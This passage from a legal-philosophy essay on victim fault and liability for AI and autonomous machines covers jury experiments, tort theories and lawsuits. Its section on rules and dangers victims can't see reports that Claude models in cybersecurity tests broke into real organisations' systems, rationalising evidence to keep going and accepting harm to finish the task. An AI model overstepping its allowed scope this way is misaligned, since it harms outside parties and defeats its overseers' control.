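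In the last phase, about two-thirds of the jurors learned a rule with a threshold, and the rest learned only rules without one. A calculator showed all of them what each division of fault would mean in money. Among jurors who had learned a threshold rule, the division of fault moved across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, and 9 of those changes favoured the victim. In the comparison group, whose jurors hadn't heard about these thresholds, it moved across them in 3 of 131 judgments.

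Across the four threshold rules, learning about a rule raised the chance of a result favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. The effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. None of the rules had a clear effect when considered separately.

The few jurors who crossed a threshold didn't mention money in their explanations. One lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the reasons given for 50. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent, just enough to make it liable for the user's share as well. This juror had assumed that the deployer led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, a detail that wasn't in the scenario. Such changes look strategic, but a juror asked to reconsider may also honestly notice something new.

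This may not hold in real trials. Many jurors were far from a threshold before they learned the rule. For the complete bar, only 23 percent of initial judgments put the victim's fault between 1 and 20 percent, where a sympathetic juror could most easily reduce it to zero. The jurors also decided alone, about imaginary people. Best and Donohue (2012), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that real juries in states with a 51 percent threshold were less likely to put the victim's share above 50 percent than juries in states without one, but the states may have differed in other ways.

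### A proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for people or companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm by accident. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which normally make each defendant pay only its own share, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

Their example of the manuscript shows what the proposal would achieve. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and the editor who uploaded the novel can't pay anything:

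| Final shares (victim, deployer, user) | Author receives if each pays its own share | Author receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 55 and 35%, with the deployer taking the AI's share | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 25, 30 and 45%, as the juror decided | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under the proposal, the author receives another $45,000 after the juror's second division, because the deployer has to cover the editor's share. He still doesn't recover the $15,000 he lost when his own share of the blame rose from 10 to 25 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal doesn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. It would solve only part of the problem in the 17 where blame moved to both victim and user.

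It also has no effect if the jury finds the deployer free of fault. The juror who blamed the AI system for the data loss but saw no separate reason to blame the company might well decide that.

One worry about the proposal is that jurors would invent a little fault for a wealthy company to make sure the victim was paid. The experiment gives some reassurance, because jurors who had learned about joint and several liability raised the deployer's fault in only 2 of the 58 judgments where they had put it at zero. But although the practice questions had described a rich deployer and a user without money, the scenarios didn't say who could afford to pay. A real jury that could see a ruined victim and a penniless user might feel more pressure to find the company at fault.

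Treating the AI system's conduct as the deployer's own would more directly address the shift of blame from machine to victim. Britain's 2018 Act does something similar by requiring courts to treat a self-driving car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. A jury given the same instruction about deployers could assign the machine's share of the blame to the deployer, and would have less reason to add it to the victim's. The deployer would then be strictly liable for some of the harm its system causes.

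## Where the comparison with road traffic breaks down

Jurors who can't blame a machine sometimes blame its victim instead, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Whether that is fair depends on how much care the victim could have taken, and the usual way to judge this is to compare her with a road user. The comparison relies on an argument like this:

1. It is fair to expect care from people who know the rules, impose similar risks on one another, can see the danger and can do something about it.
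2. Road users meet these conditions.
3. People who come into contact with autonomous machines are in much the same position as road users.
4. Therefore it is fair to expect care from them too, and to count their carelessness against them.

The conditions hold only roughly on the road, and they fail more often away from it. An adult pedestrian knows what a red light means, can see a car coming and can wait on the kerb. Austrian, Dutch, French and German law all make exceptions for children, because a child of five may do none of these things.

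### Similar risks

Two motorists who pass each other put each other in about equal danger. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, builds a theory of compensation on this fact. In his view, people have to accept the ordinary risks that members of a community impose on one another. They have a right to compensation when someone exposes them to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any they impose in return.

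A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger him, so he must pay for damage on the ground even if he flew perfectly. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk of collision, so one owes the other damages only if he was negligent. Similarly, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the damage it does, but the owner of an ordinary pet generally doesn't, because most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours.

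On this theory, liability doesn't depend on whether the risk was worth taking. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award to the dock's owner although the captain had acted reasonably. Fletcher argues that this was because the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship. He thinks the result would have been different if two ships had been sharing a buoy.

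Fletcher does allow excuses, for instance if the defendant could not have known about the risk. A designer might rely on this excuse if the machine behaved in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Fletcher treats negligence as a special case of the same idea. Motorists accept one another's ordinary driving, but a negligent driver creates more danger than the others do. If he hits someone who was driving just as badly, the risks are equal again. Fletcher thinks this explains why a victim's own negligence used to bar any recovery of damages.

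But reciprocity justifies denying compensation to a careless victim only if the victim endangered the defendant. Fletcher concedes in a footnote that many careless victims endanger only themselves, and that the reason for denying them compensation has nothing to do with reciprocity. This applies to most pedestrians, since an adult on foot has about one two-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a family car at 50 km/h. It may even apply to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, which Fletcher cites in the same footnote as an example of contributory negligence. Butterfield's fast riding endangered other people in the street, but hardly the man who had left a pole across it. Simons notes in *Philosophical Foundations of Tort Law* that other writers on the moral basis of accident law had also paid little attention to the victim's conduct.

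Counting risks over a longer period could restore the balance. Fletcher mentions a pedestrian who is hit on the way to his own parked car, and leaves open whether risks that people impose at different times cancel out. If they do, his theory could cover adults who drive about as much as they walk, though not children or people who never drive. It would not cover the company behind a fleet of driverless taxis, because pedestrians never put the company in physical danger.

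The company could reply that its passengers become pedestrians when they get out, so the same people share the benefits and the danger. Where most local people use the taxis, this is a fair reason to ask them to accept some unavoidable accidents, but not a defect that the company could have fixed.

Fletcher leaves product liability out of his theory because he thinks the market relationship between manufacturer and customer turns compensation into a form of insurance, which raises a different question of fairness. A bystander has no such relationship with the manufacturer, so a machine that injures a bystander is closer to the aircraft flying over houses.

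Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's theory altogether, finding no compelling moral reason for it. He argues that two other considerations override unequal risk: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both will usually count against the people behind a machine, who decide where it operates and make money from it. But avoidability can also count against a victim, such as someone who walks past three warning signs into a robot's work area. Fletcher's theory can't explain this, because she endangered nobody else. On Slavny's approach, the victim's opportunity to avoid the danger matters much more than whether she posed a danger herself.

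### Choosing to take a risk

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen considers what a self-driving car should do when it can no longer avoid hitting somebody. Kauppinen thinks it matters who created the danger, as well as which choice would do the least harm overall.

In one of Kauppinen's examples, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, so she must either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not steer towards the man, even though steering would risk one life instead of three, because the students' recklessness created the danger. In another version, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners off a closed route and into traffic. The runners couldn't have known the signs were wrong, so Kauppinen thinks the driver should treat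 them like anyone else and risk one life to save three.

In general, Kauppinen thinks a person should bear a danger if she voluntarily did something she should have known might create it, and had a reasonable alternative. Philosophers call such a person "liable" to harm, meaning the harm would not violate her rights. Being liable in this sense differs from having a legal duty to pay, and it doesn't imply that she deserves blame.

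In Tempe, Herzberg's position was somewhere between the students' and the runners', because the brick pattern and the signs gave pedestrians conflicting guidance.

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the users of self-driving cars. Jerry looks after his car well, but a freak malfunction sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. The argument for choosing the ravine is roughly this:

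1. Jerry chose to use the car, and he should have known that this might put somebody in serious danger.
2. That choice makes him liable to some of the harm, even though he was careful.
3. Janey is not liable, because sunbathing in a park carries only a negligible risk of creating such an emergency.
4. If a neutral person can decide where an unavoidable danger falls, it should fall on someone who is liable to it.
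5. The programmer is neutral between Jerry and Janey, and should therefore make the car protect Janey.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would object to the first two steps on the grounds that Jerry did the same as every other user of a self-driving car and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame, but somebody has to bear the danger, and it arose from his choice rather than Janey's.

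This reply depends on how much choice Jerry had. Someone who takes a driverless taxi because he is blind and no bus runs nearby has fewer alternatives than someone out driving for pleasure. If the taxi is also safer than one with a human driver, his choice reduced the danger to Janey. Kauppinen's condition about reasonable alternatives can excuse the blind passenger, but the argument has to include a comparison with what users would otherwise do.

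Others object that users should choose their own car's settings. Morality doesn't always require people to sacrifice themselves for strangers, so a human driver about to hit someone might be entitled not to steer into a ravine instead. Kauppinen answers that a user who chooses a setting in advance faces only a tiny chance of dying, so asking him to accept that risk is much less demanding. A user who chose to protect himself would also be arranging for an innocent person to be harmed in his place.

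Kauppinen thinks that Jerry is only slightly liable, because he was careful, and that Janey should ideally share the danger. If that is physically impossible, the car could choose at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance for Janey. This is fairer in principle than always sacrificing the same person, but it might scare buyers into keeping cars that are more dangerous.

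The car would also have to distinguish the reckless students from the lost runners. Kauppinen, writing when self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, thought they would be unable to do this for some time. One suggested compromise is to make human drivers take over in places where a collision with other people is likely. Kauppinen accepts that this would probably cause more accidents in total. That is a serious drawback, especially as a driver with half a second to react may not be able to tell why someone is in the road either.

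The argument also leaves out the designer. The people who built and sold Jerry's car made choices that helped create the danger, and they profited from it. The car can't direct a crash at them because they aren't there, but they can be required to pay compensation. So even if Jerry should bear more of the physical danger than Janey, he shouldn't necessarily bear more of the cost than the manufacturer.

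Away from the road, users are often in no physical danger. Someone who sends a software agent to do a job over the internet may be thousands of miles from anyone it harms, so the only way to make her bear the risk is to make her pay for the harm.

### Rules and dangers that victims can't see

A pedestrian can usually see the traffic and knows which rules apply to it. The organisations whose computer systems Claude models entered during security tests had neither advantage. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed three of these cases on July 30 and describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January.

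In each test, Anthropic asked a model to break into a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside firm, connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident involving its own models.

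In the three cases disclosed in July, the organisations' security was weak. Anthropic said the models had used only basic techniques and had exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

A lawyer for the testers might compare these organisations to a pedestrian who crosses without looking. Every organisation on the internet knows that strangers will try to get in, and setting a strong password takes little effort. It is also a precaution that organisations need anyway because of criminals, unlike those in *Le Roy Fibre* that landowners would have needed only against a negligent railway. It could therefore be fair to reduce an organisation's compensation for its own losses.

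But weak security does not seem to make the testers less culpable. A pedestrian who ignores a red light obstructs drivers who are entitled to proceed. No rule entitles a company to enter somebody else's computer system, so an organisation with a weak password does not obstruct anyone. The organisation also had no notice of the test, so although it could protect itself against intruders in general, it could not avoid this particular danger as a pedestrian can avoid a busy road.

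The testers also had good reason to expect that the victims of a badly contained test would tend to have weak security, because a model looking for a way into a computer system is most likely to succeed where security is poor. They could not reasonably rely on the victims' passwords to prevent harm, since the model was practising how to defeat that kind of defence.

Anthropic and its partner had better precautions available. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026), it attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and said it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, so containing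 them was more important.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it suggested that they had arguably been reasonable to think the real systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to complete the task. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

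Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, though its tests before release had not shown that they could be this severe. It therefore had reason to foresee this kind of harm, if not its extent. But neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, and Anthropic looked for the incidents and disclosed them itself. These facts affect how culpable Anthropic was, regardless of how strong the victims' passwords were.

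Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible attitude to repairs, but it doesn't settle how much blame Anthropic's partner deserves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Their culpability may differ from that of testers who failed to notice that a model was connected. An outsider harmed by the model would find either test equally hard to anticipate.

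Some victims had no way to take precautions. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model downloaded user data in bulk. If an organisation's password was weak, its users hadn't chosen it and couldn't change it, so the weak password should not count against them. A passenger in a carelessly driven car is in a similar position, except that she knows who is driving.

A lawsuit over such incidents may not settle how the victims' security should affect their compensation. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations accuse Anthropic and four other AI developers of breaking California law. These are only allegations. The plaintiffs seek a court order to change the companies' conduct, so there would be no compensation to reduce.

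### The capacity to take care

Unlike an organisation, which can choose a better password, some people can't take the care that others expect of them. *Raine v. OpenAI* raises this problem for ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies without a person directing each one.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of using OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). TechSpot reports that they accuse the company of distributing a defective product, putting profits ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents about dangers it knew of.

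OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that the cause, if there was one, was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Futurism reports. Among other breaches of its terms of service, it alleged that he was too young to use ChatGPT.

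The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said the company was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

*Raine* is still at an early stage. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits over deaths (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026), and the court's order lists *Raine* among the coordinated cases (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, the court was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

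OpenAI makes several separate arguments in its defence. If ChatGPT did not contribute to the teenager's death, the claim fails whether or not he was at fault. If his use of it was unforeseeable, that would bear on whether the design was defective or negligent. OpenAI treats him somewhat like a pedestrian who broke a traffic rule only in its argument about the terms of service.

An age limit in a company's terms of service only slightly resembles a red light. A public authority decides where to put a red light, and people see it when they need the warning, whereas the company writes its own terms and many users never read them. The company also can't remove its duty to take care merely by forbidding the people who most need protection to use its product. If it has good reason to believe that teenagers use the product anyway, it is like a driver passing a school, who can't rely on every child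 to obey the rules. The age limit would count for more if the company took effective steps to enforce it.

The chatbot's directions to seek help could support either side. If OpenAI's figure is right, the chatbot responded to signs of danger many times. But that repetition may also be evidence that the danger was apparent and that repeating the advice was not enough, much as McGee's 23 strikeouts were evidence that Tesla's warnings were not working. A court would need the full conversations, and evidence about what else the company could have done, to decide between these readings.

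It is unfair to expect a person in a suicidal crisis to protect himself as a calm adult would. He may understand a warning and still be unable to act on it, which is part of why he needs protection. Under Austrian traffic law, a driver may not trust someone whose behaviour shows that he can't cope with traffic. A designer whose product can detect similar signs has just as much reason to allow for them.

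Vulnerability doesn't excuse every kind of carelessness. A depressed adult who uses an AI system to prepare a tax return may be quite able to check the figures. Her depression matters only if it made checking them harder, which can't be inferred from the diagnosis alone.

Sometimes another person can take care on the vulnerable person's behalf. After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a child may be in distress. Parents can hardly be at fault for not using controls that did not yet exist. It is reasonable to expect more of parents who have such controls and know about them, but a parent's failure to use the controls would still not be the child's fault.

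Whether OpenAI was culpable depends on what it knew about the danger to such users and whether it neglected safeguards that would have helped, not on whether the teenager had agreed to its terms.

### When a victim's fault should count

The comparison with traffic works well for some machines that are not used on roads. Suppose a warehouse keeps its robots behind a gate, with a button that stops them for ten seconds so that someone can cross. The safety rules are on the wall, and every worker has practised using the button. If a worker climbs over the gate to save time and a robot with a faulty sensor hits her, it seems fair to reduce her compensation.

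It would be less fair if any of these arrangements were missing. A rule that exists only in the robot manufacturer's contract with the warehouse can't guide the workers, who have never seen it. Public rules are better if someone other than the manufacturer has approved them, since a manufacturer might otherwise prohibit every situation its machines handle badly.

Warnings matter even where the rules are public. A visitor may know that robots have priority behind the gate but not realise that a robot sometimes comes out to collect a parcel. She would know when to stand back if a light flashed, but not if she had only been given a general warning that robots may behave unexpectedly.

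The precaution also has to place little burden on the person expected to take it. Pressing the button takes ten seconds, so a worker who crosses 60 times a day loses ten minutes. If her manager penalises her for falling behind, using the button may cost her a day's bonus. If she climbs over the gate instead, she does so partly because of how the operator organised the work.

Finally, the worker must have a real chance to use the precaution. Someone with two seconds to get out of the way can't use a button on the far side of the warehouse, and a worker in a wheelchair may not be able to reach one at shoulder height. If the robot gives no sign that its sensor has failed, the worker can't be expected to respond to the failure, though she can still be expected to stay behind the gate.

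These conditions come in degrees, so comparative fault suits them better than a complete bar to compensation. An organisation with a weak password could easily have changed it and had plenty of time to do so, but it had no notice of the test that harmed it. That might justify a small reduction in its compensation, whereas the worker who climbed over the gate for no good reason might lose much more.
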